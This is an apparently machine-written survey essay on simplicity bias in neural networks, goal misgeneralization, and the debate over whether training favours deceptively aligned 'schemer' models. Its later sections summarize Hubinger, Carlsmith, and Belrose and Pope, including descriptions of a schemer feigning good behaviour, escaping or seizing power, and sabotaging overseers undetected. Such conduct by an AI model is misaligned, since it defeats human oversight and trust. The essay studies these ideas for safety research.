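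Even in the weakly biased network, random weights produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. That bias was still too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also halves the probability of any single function, so the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to produce a function of one complexity as of another. If the probability fell slightly more slowly, as $2^{-0.9K}$ for a function with $K$ bits of complexity, the network would tend to overfit. Functions that were 100 bits more complex would, as a group, be $2^{100} \times 2^{-90} = 2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to come up.

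Mingard and colleagues multiplied these preferences by the chance that a function of each complexity fits a random training set. The product predicted quite well the complexity of the functions that both networks learned, for several targets and training set sizes. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also generalized worse as the bias weakened.

The theory is meant to explain why large networks generalize at all. Mingard and colleagues treat why one working network generalizes better than another as a separate question. Features learned by gradient descent may play a large part in that difference, and they suspect that biases introduced by the training algorithm account for much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4. Which of two goals an agent learns may also depend on these features and biases, because an agent that has learned either goal already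 generalizes to new levels of the kind used in training.

### From simple functions to simple goals

To see how the counting might apply to goals, suppose a network's weights are 100 on-off switches. Behaving according to a simple goal requires 30 of them to be in particular positions, and a more complicated goal requires 40. The simple goal leaves 70 switches free, which gives 2⁷⁰ settings, while the complicated goal leaves 60 free, which gives 2⁶⁰. The simple goal therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings. If training picked one of these settings at random, the network would end up with the simple goal 1,024 times out of 1,025.

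Langosco and colleagues cite the work on the parameter-function map to support their expectation that agents will learn easy proxies. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their children. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, suggesting that by default an agent will learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. It gives a geometric version of the switch argument. In a space of three weights, fixing one weight leaves a plane and fixing two leaves a line, and a search through the space is more likely to hit the plane. The post presents this as a guess. It proposes training several hundred networks and measuring how much room each solution leaves, but reports no experiments.

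The 1,024-to-1 advantage is over a single more complex goal. There may be about 1,024 times as many goals at that higher level of complexity, in which case they would together occupy as much of weight space as the simple goal. Training data rule out many of these goals, because each example with a yes-or-no label eliminates roughly half of the functions that fit the earlier examples only by accident. No example eliminates a proxy that coincides with the intended goal in every training situation. The counting argument is therefore most useful for comparing two specific goals that both fit the data for a systematic reason, such as "run right" and "get the coin" in CoinRun.

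### An agent that chops down all the trees

The post's main example of simple behaviour giving way to complex behaviour is Tree Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees, and earns one point for each tree it chops down. When fewer than ten trees are left, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

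where $n$ is the number of trees standing. This comes to 26% with seven trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. The best long-run strategy is to hold back when trees are scarce. The environment never resets, and a single policy learns continuously from 256 copies of the grid.

At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. While it was this unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore compatible with goals ranging from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. As its skill grew, it chopped trees even when only one to three were left, and most of the grids lost all their trees. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end, it was hardly more likely than a random agent to chop when six or fewer trees remained, but it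 chopped readily when there were seven or more. Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in runs with other random seeds. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

A simplicity bias would explain why indiscriminate chopping came first, but so would the structure of the task. Holding back makes no difference to the reward until an agent is good enough at chopping to exhaust the trees, so almost any learner would learn to chop before learning to hold back. A commenter on the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much of weight space each solution occupies. The agent also replaced the simple goal with a more complicated rule once indiscriminate chopping reduced its reward.

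Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments fits the post's conclusion less well. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it over 200 steps, when they were often all gone. The post interprets the result as showing that the agent learned "collect shields and apples" rather than the longer "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples". But Shah and colleagues report that the agent collected more shields than one trained on long episodes and fewer than one that always preferred shields to apples. Ranking separate goals by length cannot predict this kind of compromise between them.

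### A short goal can require a long policy

A network's weights specify a policy, and the length of a goal is not the same as the length of the policy that achieves it. The LessWrong post acknowledges this difference in a footnote and assumes that simple goals generally allow simple policies, while complex goals allow only complex ones.

Tree Gridworld is a counterexample to the first half of this assumption. "Chop as many trees as possible in the long run" is about as short as "chop every tree you can reach". But a policy that achieves the long-run goal has to track how many trees are left and stop chopping when that number falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on the regrowth formula, which is not part of the stated goal.

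How much simplicity favours one goal over another depends on how the network produces its behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a habit of chopping everything takes 50 bits to specify and a habit of chopping sustainably takes 200. If the network consists of habits, chopping everything is simpler by 150 bits. Now suppose the network contains a general planner, which takes 500 bits and can work out how to achieve any goal it is given, and that each goal takes 10 bits to state. Planning for either goal then takes 510 bits in total, so simplicity favours neither. The habit of chopping everything is still the shortest solution overall. In a more varied world, the habits would need more bits while the planner might not, so planning could become the shorter solution. Anyone who compares the lengths of goals directly is therefore assuming that the network plans, which an agent as small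 as the one in Tree Gridworld may not do.

### The bias depends on the activation function

Simplicity bias also varies between networks. Earlier work traced much of it to the ReLU, a widely used activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns all others into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built on this work by replacing the ReLU with a flexible curve, typically defined by about 50 adjustable points, and having an algorithm search for the shape that generalized best on each task. They measured a trained network's complexity by its total variation, the sum of all the rises and falls in its output along a straight path between two training examples.

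On standard image classification tasks, the new activation functions gave little improvement. When the search started from the ReLU, it ended with a curve very similar to one already in common use. The new activation functions clearly helped when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes. On that task, networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. On 16 tabular datasets, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, the new activation functions closed the gap. A strong simplicity bias therefore suits some tasks but reduces accuracy on others.

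One of their experiments resembles a choice between goals. Each training image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10, and either part was enough to predict the label. In the tests, only one of the two parts was informative. A network with ReLUs relied on the digits, which are the simpler feature, and got only about 10% right when it had to use the photographs, no better than guessing. Changing only the activation function made the network rely more on the photographs.

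The change was only partial. The network was still less accurate on the photographs than one trained on data in which only the photographs were informative, and with enough training it again relied mainly on the digits. The tendency to rely on the simpler feature therefore persisted, but its strength depended on a design choice unrelated to the data or the reward. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that widening the distribution of initial weights weakened the simplicity bias in tanh networks but hardly changed it in ReLU networks.

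### Does calling it simplicity explain anything?

A theorem in classical learning theory applies to learners that choose from a simple class of functions, meaning one with limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Such a learner's performance on enough training data is a reliable guide to its performance on new data from the same source. The theorem doesn't cover large neural networks because they can fit even random labels. Many newer explanations of generalization therefore appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that a network learns.

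Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this leaves a gap, since they know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like the application of a familiar scientific principle. They cite the work of Mingard and colleagues as an example of this approach.

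Valle Pérez and colleagues derived a guarantee that limits a network's expected error, based on $P(S)$, the probability that random weights fit the training data. It assumes that training samples the successful weight settings roughly evenly. For a convolutional network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss other guarantees of this kind and argue that they are tight only if the data suit the preferences the theory assumes. Mingard and colleagues would accept much of this, since they attribute the success of networks to the bias combined with structure in the data.

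The gap matters less for predictions about proxy goals, which need networks to favour functions that score low on some measure of complexity, whether or not that preference is a good one. Sterkenburg and colleagues also raise a problem that is harder to avoid. The length of a description depends on the language, so a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another.

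Counting parameters does not solve this. The curves $y = \sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, yet for any $n$ there is a set of $n$ points that these curves can divide into two groups in every possible way, because one finely tuned number can hold any amount of information. This is a problem for the LessWrong post, which measures the simplicity of a goal by how few parameters a network needs to specify it.

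### The choice of language

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any set of preferences counts as a simplicity bias under some code. For example, a function that a learner gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 can be assigned a 10-bit code. If every other function's code length is set the same way, the functions the learner prefers will have the shortest codes. The claim that networks prefer simple functions can therefore be tested only if someone fixes the measure of simplicity before looking at what networks prefer. The experiments on Boolean functions largely meet this standard because they use Lempel–Ziv complexity, a general-purpose measure not designed for neural networks. The usual explanation of CoinRun doesn't meet it, because that explanation came after the result.

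This objection matters little for very long descriptions. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. But a translator can easily take thousands of bits, and in the switch example an advantage of 10 bits was enough to decide the outcome almost every time.

Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring the links between deep learning and Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours short programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is sceptical that this method, which might seem to offer a neutral standard, gives the preference for simplicity a foundation, partly because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method for predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build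 a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method will never learn to predict it. Every learner that anyone can run therefore fails on some computable patterns, and which ones depends on its design.

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of Solomonoff induction but give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They propose instead to measure how accessible something is to a learner, given the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only the title to identify it. Similarly, a goal that would take many bits to specify from scratch could take few for a network that already represents the goal's components. An intended goal that looks complicated might then have little or no disadvantage against a crude proxy.

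Two reasonable measures of simplicity can disagree about which of two goals is simpler. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a corridor with rooms numbered from 0 to 127. It trains only in odd-numbered rooms from 41 to 78, where it earns a reward for cleaning, and in even-numbered rooms outside that range, where it earns a reward for leaving the room alone. "Clean the odd-numbered rooms" and "clean rooms 41 to 78" both earn full reward in training. But a robot with the first goal would clean room 99 and not room 50, while a robot with the second would do the reverse.

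The first goal, cleaning the odd-numbered rooms, can be written as a list of 128 alternating zeros and ones (0101…). The Lempel–Ziv method splits this list into three words, whether read forwards or backwards. The second goal is a run of zeros, then ones, then zeros, which splits into four words. Multiplying by 7 gives complexities of 21 and 28, so the first goal is simpler by this measure. If the probability of a function halves with each bit of complexity, random weights should produce the first goal 2⁷ = 128 times as often as the second. Total variation along the corridor gives the opposite ranking, because the first goal switches between cleaning and not cleaning 127 times and the second only twice.

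| | Clean the odd-numbered rooms | Clean rooms 41 to 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | 21 (simpler) | 28 |
| Changes along the corridor | 127 | 2 (simpler) |

The ranking a real network would follow probably depends on how it receives the room number. If the number arrives as seven binary digits, as in the Boolean experiments, the network can identify odd-numbered rooms from the last digit alone, but it must combine several digits to identify rooms 41 to 78. If the number arrives as a single quantity, the robot's position along the corridor, the rule for odd-numbered rooms oscillates 64 times from one end to the other, and spectral bias favours the single block of rooms 41 to 78. With the same rewards and the same two goals, the robot would probably clean room 99 in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

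## Whether simplicity favours a model that only pretends to share the goal

In the corridor example, only a few goals fitted the robot's rewards, but almost any long-term goal, however simple, can motivate a schemer to behave well in training. Some AI safety researchers conclude that a bias towards simplicity makes scheming the default outcome for highly capable systems. Critics answer that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize.

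### Three models with the same score

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that scheming is the default. He assumed that training is varied enough to expose every crude proxy. An agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin, for example, would soon meet levels where the coin is elsewhere. A model can then score perfectly only if it fully understands what its designers want.

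Hubinger described three kinds of model that meet this standard, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. An internally aligned model has the intended goal, as Jesus has the same values as God. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what its designers want and do it, as Martin Luther studied the Bible to obey it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other goal and behaves well for strategic reasons, like Blaise Pascal, who in the analogy would rather do mathematics but follows the Bible to stay out of hell. All three behave identically in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

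Hubinger thought that researchers understood these biases too poorly to rely on a single account, so he worked through two. Under high path dependence, the final model depends heavily on the course of training. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized in completely different ways, which supports this account. Under low path dependence, similar training runs arrive at essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second, citing grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that training produces functions in proportions similar to those produced by random weights.

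### If the course of training matters

Hubinger's first comparison starts with a model that has rough proxies for the goal and a growing knowledge of the world. Because gradient descent favours whichever change improves performance fastest, training will probably produce the kind of model it can reach in a few steps that each improve performance a lot.

To become internally aligned, the model must perfect its proxies before it learns how its own training works. Hubinger considered this order unlikely for any complicated goal. A nearly correct proxy already gets most of the available reward, so further corrections add less and less reward. Much of the early improvement on hard tasks comes instead from understanding the world. He expected gradient descent to improve the proxies and this understanding together, so the model would understand its training while its proxies were still flawed.

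At that point the model knows more about its designers' wishes than its proxies reflect, and any change that uses this knowledge will raise its score. One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own representation of what the designers want, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. The pointer is hard to get exactly right. "What this person says" and "what the head of the company says" usually agree, but varied training will include cases where they don't, and each mistake lowers the model's reward. Hubinger compared such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If it sees a human first, it will keep following the human even after it learns which animal is its mother.

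He thinks the route to scheming is shorter. Training only has to extend the existing proxies over time, so that a model that pursues gold coins in the current episode comes to pursue them for ever. If the model understands its training, it can work out that it will get more coins in the long run by doing whatever its designers want for now. This single change leads it to use everything it knows about their wishes to choose its behaviour. After that, training would do little to alter the goal, because any other long-term goal would produce the same score.

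These stories are plausible, but Hubinger did not measure the length of any route. He considered only one route to each kind of model and acknowledged that a proper estimate would add up all of them. The story about scheming also requires that gradient descent, which works by small adjustments, can easily extend the model's goal further into the future. A model that cares slightly more about the future may not yet have any reason to pretend, in which case the first adjustments would bring no reward.

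### If every run ends in the same place

For the second comparison, Hubinger divided a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. If $K$ stands for description length, then

$$K_{\text{model}} = K_{\text{world}} + K_{\text{planner}} + K_{\text{goal}}$$

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in how their goal is described. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model needs a description of a pointer that always picks out that goal. A schemer needs only a description of the simplest long-term goal, such as having more paperclips. As the intended goal gets more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer and the third does not, so beyond some point the schemer is the simplest of the three.

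He also made the argument by counting. There is essentially one way to be Jesus and there are several ways to be Luther, but there are vast numbers of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything at all. The two versions fit together if a model's probability halves with each extra bit, as it does in the approximate rule for random weights. The odds in favour of the schemer are then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})} = 2^{\,K_{\text{aligned goal}} - K_{\text{schemer's goal}}}$$

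Hubinger described the exponent as the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". If it is 10, the odds against them are 1,024 to 1, and he thought a modest measure such as combining several models might be enough. If it is 10,000, they might need a fundamentally different way of training. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

### Strict and hazy counting

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. Suppose Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is weak evidence of where he ate.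 Gradient descent might likewise favour one kind of model over another, however many models of each kind there are.

A large ratio can also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still in play, 100 extra steps will cancel the ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But if a schemer and an honest model earn exactly the same reward, no number of steps will separate them on that basis. The example therefore helps only if scheming puts a model at a disadvantage in training, as Carlsmith thinks it does, or if some other bias counts against it.

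The hazy version of the argument does influence Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters here. For example, he gives little weight to the possibility that a model would behave well to win pay rises for the staff who developed it, because that depends on one peculiar motive. He calls the hazy argument informal and unprincipled, and says he would like a better one.

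### How much a simpler goal saves

There could be many possible schemers without any of them being simple, so Carlsmith assesses simplicity separately. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, so that each concept takes up at most a million parameters. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would then save no more than a millionth of the model's capacity compared with a model whose goal was honesty.

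A schemer's simpler goal should save even less than this. A schemer has to understand honesty anyway, because it has to know what its overseers want to see. The saving therefore depends only on the extra information needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, it can give each of them a 50-bit address. Pointing to an intended goal of roughly average complexity, instead of the simplest goal available, then takes at most about 50 extra bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion.

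How much 50 bits matters depends on how simplicity affects training, and Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. Simplicity might help only indirectly, by freeing parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, and 50 parameters in a trillion would then make almost no difference. Alternatively, training might favour simple models even when they earn no more reward, as the experiments with random weights suggest. If every extra bit halves a model's probability, an advantage of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith's tiny fraction is therefore reassuring only if simplicity helps indirectly. The figure of 10¹⁵ is no more reliable, since nobody has shown that bits in an imagined list of addresses correspond to how likely gradient descent is to produce each goal.

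The simplicity argument also implies that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, even if that goal is unrelated to its training. Carlsmith's example is a model that is trained to collect gold coins and ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. He doubts that this would happen, and in most accounts of scheming the model's goal instead grows out of its training.

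Selection this strong could also remove the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well partly to protect its current goal from modification, but good behaviour does not protect that goal if training will turn it into something simpler anyway. The low-path-dependence argument is therefore in tension with an idea central to the other argument, that a schemer's goal stays fixed once scheming begins.

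### What pretending costs

Hubinger accepted that schemers do worse on speed, meaning they need more computation to produce an answer. An internally aligned model can pursue its goal directly, while a schemer must first work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Carlsmith adds that a schemer must keep checking whether it could now escape or seize power, and must judge this accurately despite traps set by its overseers. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, avoiding detection takes still more reasoning.

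Carlsmith roughly estimates the effect for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of those steps, scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. By his earlier figure, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

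He does not claim much precision for this estimate. It may not hold for a model that can remember an earlier decision to scheme, or one that can reason about scheming in parallel with its task. Both effects could also be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as how early developers stop training or how much reasoning they let a model write out.

Hubinger was pessimistic about using speed as a defence because he thought models selected for speed would generalize badly. He cited a machine translation experiment that varied the size of part of the network. The smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. But network size is an imperfect measure of speed. Carlsmith measures an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters it takes up, so one could almost as easily read the experiment as evidence against selecting for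 simplicity.

### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope criticize the counting argument by applying it to whether trained networks overfit, a question with a known answer. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore far more ways to overfit than to generalize, so the strict counting argument implies that training should almost always produce networks that overfit.

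Their example is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. With 10,000 possible values for each number, counting from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible problems, and each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from problems to answers is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The network trained on 992 problems and generalized to new ones, even though almost none of the functions that fit its training data would. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit that data perfectly. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these that get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

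Neural networks generalize even though they can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new examples right, compared with 50% for guessing and 98.5% for a network trained normally. The bad networks were close to the good one in weight space, so gradient descent could have found them in ordinary training but did not.

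This is a strong objection to the strict argument, and in one respect it is better than the usual complaint that counting ignores selection. Engineers can build a car, even though most arrangements of its parts don't work, because they can see which ones do. But with overfitting, as with scheming, the good and bad solutions score equally well in training, so something other than the score must have favoured the networks that generalize.

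### Functions, programs and weights

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions. He said his own argument relies on counting the ways to implement them, and that this count correctly predicts generalization. For example, a great many programs produce a straight line through some points, because a short program for the line leaves plenty of room for extra code that changes nothing. A count of functions would include the line only once, alongside the many functions that memorize the points and do something else in between.

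In the earlier example of 100 on-off switches, suppose a rule for addition needs 40 switches in particular positions and the other 60 have no effect. The rule then has 2⁶⁰ settings. Suppose also that a table of memorized answers takes 90 switches, and the remaining 10 determine the outputs on all other problems. Up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions then overfit, and only one generalizes. But the functions that overfit have only 1,024 settings in total, so a random choice among the settings that fit the data would favour the rule by 2⁵⁰ to 1.

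The same kind of count can favour scheming. Suppose that knowledge of the world and the ability to plan take up 60 switches, and the other 40 hold the goal. Specifying the intended goal takes 20 of those 40, which leaves 20 free and allows 2²⁰ settings. Specifying that the model has some long-term goal takes only 5. The other 35 can be in any position, because whatever long-term goal they specify will motivate good behaviour in training. That allows 2³⁵ settings, so schemers are 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as common. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a counting method that predicts generalization can also predict a schemer.

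Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes this point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. He sees counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument, because a simple specification leaves many bits free and the counting argument counts those free bits. For example, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and if nothing specifies the rest, whatever happens to be in the computer's memory will complete the sentence.

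Another commenter asked what counting goals adds once simplicity determines how probable each one is. The number of losing tickets in a lottery matters because every ticket has the same chance, but if some goals are much more probable than others, we learn little from their number alone. The commenter also pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to make agents seek it. Countless bizarre goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agents did not learn them. Byrnes replied that such agents are far too limited to scheme, and agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger where scheming is impossible.

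A count of programs is relevant only if gradient descent treats networks in the same way. Belrose replied to Hubinger that arguments about idealized programs have no established connection to neural networks, and challenged him to make the argument with the actual distribution of initial weights. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it is very hard to get from low-level facts about weights to a high-level property such as deception, and that nobody yet understands the space of weights well enough.

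The overfitting parody therefore refutes arguments that count functions, but not arguments that count weight settings. The experiments with random weights support counting weight settings for small networks and simple functions. Applying this method to scheming would require knowing what share of the weight settings that produce capable models with full reward produce schemers. Nobody has measured or derived this share, and in the switch example it depends entirely on how many switches each goal needs.

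### Ignorance about goals

Belrose and Pope think the counting argument has a more basic problem than the choice of what to count, which is that it relies on the principle of indifference. According to this principle, someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give every outcome the same probability. This works for the faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often, but it fails for the angles at which a die can come to rest, since dice almost never end up balanced on a corner. If the only two outcomes are that something happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

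An exchange on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 took up the same issue through Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on the circumference, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circumference. Picking the two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. The writer who raised the paradox argued that a "random goal" is just as ambiguous until someone specifies the process that produces it.

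A commenter replied that for AI the choice of process makes little difference, since friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals without specific information about friendliness built in. The writer objected that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. Presumably very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, the writer argued, yet evolution has produced many such animals with legs. The writer eventually accepted that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train AI systems.

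Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, also turns to biology, comparing counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. These comparisons are weaker than the one with overfitting. Natural selection can act directly on legs and working proteins because they help an organism survive, but the argument about scheming assumes that schemers and honest models get the same reward in training.

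Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope distinguishes two kinds of argument. One makes a claim about the biases of gradient descent, for example that they favour simplicity and that simplicity favours schemers. The other assumes we don't know those biases and asks how worried we should be given that ignorance. The hazy counting argument is of the second kind. Carlsmith thinks it is little discredited by the fact that neural networks generalise well where a similar counting argument would predict overfitting. Suppose a town has far more cinemas than golf courses, and Bob turns out to have played golf last week. That is surprising, but it gives us little reason to be confident that he didn't also eat at one of the town's many Chinese restaurants.

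Carlsmith argues that overfitting is relevant only if someone can name a property that gradient descent favours and show that networks that generalize have it and schemers lack it. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it may favour schemers. Smoothness is another, and Belrose and Pope argue that it would count against a model whose behaviour changes suddenly. Carlsmith would welcome such evidence, and says that if it exists, the merits of counting arguments matter much less.

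Belrose answered that an investigator should always look for evidence instead of spreading probability evenly over the possible goals, and that there is no natural way to divide up those goals. This is a fair objection to any precise number from the hazy argument. It also does not justify a very low number, because someone who cannot count the possible goals has no basis for saying that schemers are rare.

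### Whether a network has a place for a goal

Hubinger's sum of description lengths, like the switch example, treats the goal as a separate part of the model. On the underlying view, which Belrose and Pope call goal realism, one can change what is in this "goal slot" and the rest of the model will pursue the new goal just as well. Belrose and Pope instead hold goal reductionism, the view that a goal is only a description of how the system behaves.

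One of their reasons comes from the researcher Beren Millidge, whom they quote as arguing that a system able to pursue any goal cannot specialize and must keep information that is useless for its present goal. Networks also usually perform better when they train as a whole on one task than when engineers assemble them from separate, reusable modules. Both points make a separate goal slot unlikely in a system with a narrow task. The argument is less persuasive for systems that must follow many different instructions, because they need to be able to change goals.

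Their second reason is that even an explicit inner goal may not control behaviour in the expected way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimated risk. One might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it searched through enormous numbers of plans, Belrose and Pope would expect it to find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever without operating on anyone, rather than a cunning plan such as blackmailing the hospital's administrators.

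The example shows that a search for high scores need not lead to scheming. The system still fails badly, in a way nobody intended. It also has little in common with the planner in Hubinger's argument, which understands the world well enough to predict how its overseers will react.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but the goals "snap at flies" and "snap at small black dots" would have served its ancestors equally well, so natural selection cannot have favoured one over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

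That answer removes the philosophical puzzle, but a reductionist who describes a frog entirely in terms of behaviour still needs to predict whether it will snap at a black dot that is not a fly. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents a similar test when they showed them a coin in the middle of a level. Belrose and Pope accept that their view leaves open which patterns from the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

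Reductionism weakens the argument for scheming more than it weakens the general worry about proxies. If a model has no separate goal, nobody can swap a complicated goal for a simple one while keeping everything else the same, so there is no saving in description length. Carlsmith raises a milder form of this problem: the reasoning that scheming requires might need parameters of its own, which would make the schemer's planner longer than an honest model's. He nevertheless thinks that reductionism leaves something out. A person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there has represented a goal and worked out how to achieve it, and an AI system could do the same without having a separate component for goals.

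### Whether the model can already scheme

Byrnes thinks people disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Deception needs long-term planning, which a network with random weights cannot do, so a simple count of all possible networks would make scheming seem very unlikely. But he takes the debate to be about powerful systems that can already plan and deceive. If training has produced those abilities, their rarity among all networks no longer counts against scheming.

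Carlsmith's conclusion has similar conditions. In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, he supposes that advanced models will have goals and understand their own situation, that a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming, and that schemers would perform almost perfectly in training. He then asks why anyone would assume that training had produced something other than a schemer. These assumptions rule out most of Belrose and Pope's reasons for thinking scheming unlikely, since they doubt that networks will have goals of the required kind at all. Their estimate of 0.1% or less is not conditional on any of these assumptions.

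A model can also meet some of these assumptions without meeting them all. When Carlsmith asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, what Hubinger meant by deceptive alignment, it explained the idea accurately. A model can therefore know about the strategy without having any long-term goal that the strategy would serve. Hubinger guessed that language models that learn only to predict text would not become deceptive, because prediction is a simple enough goal for training to instil directly. He was more worried about training such a model further for something harder to specify, such as human approval.

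## The case that salient features and training history decide the goal

The debate about scheming depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the share of weight settings that produce a schemer. Researchers who work with small maze-solving agents can at least measure what their agents pursue. Their results suggest that a general bias towards smooth or simple functions predicts little until one also knows which features are most salient to the network (those it most readily learns to rely on) and what it has already learned to pursue.

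### A maze agent with several goals

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere, much as the CoinRun agents ignored the coin. The researchers then trained more networks with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, using a larger region for each network. The cheese was now often away from the corner itself, so going there no longer earned full reward. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

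*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines how the network whose training region was 5 × 5 squares behaves in mazes of up to 25 × 25. In some new mazes the agent goes to the cheese, in others it heads for the top right, and in a few it does neither. An earlier blog post on the same work, with the same title (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), rules out too little training as the cause of this varied behavior.

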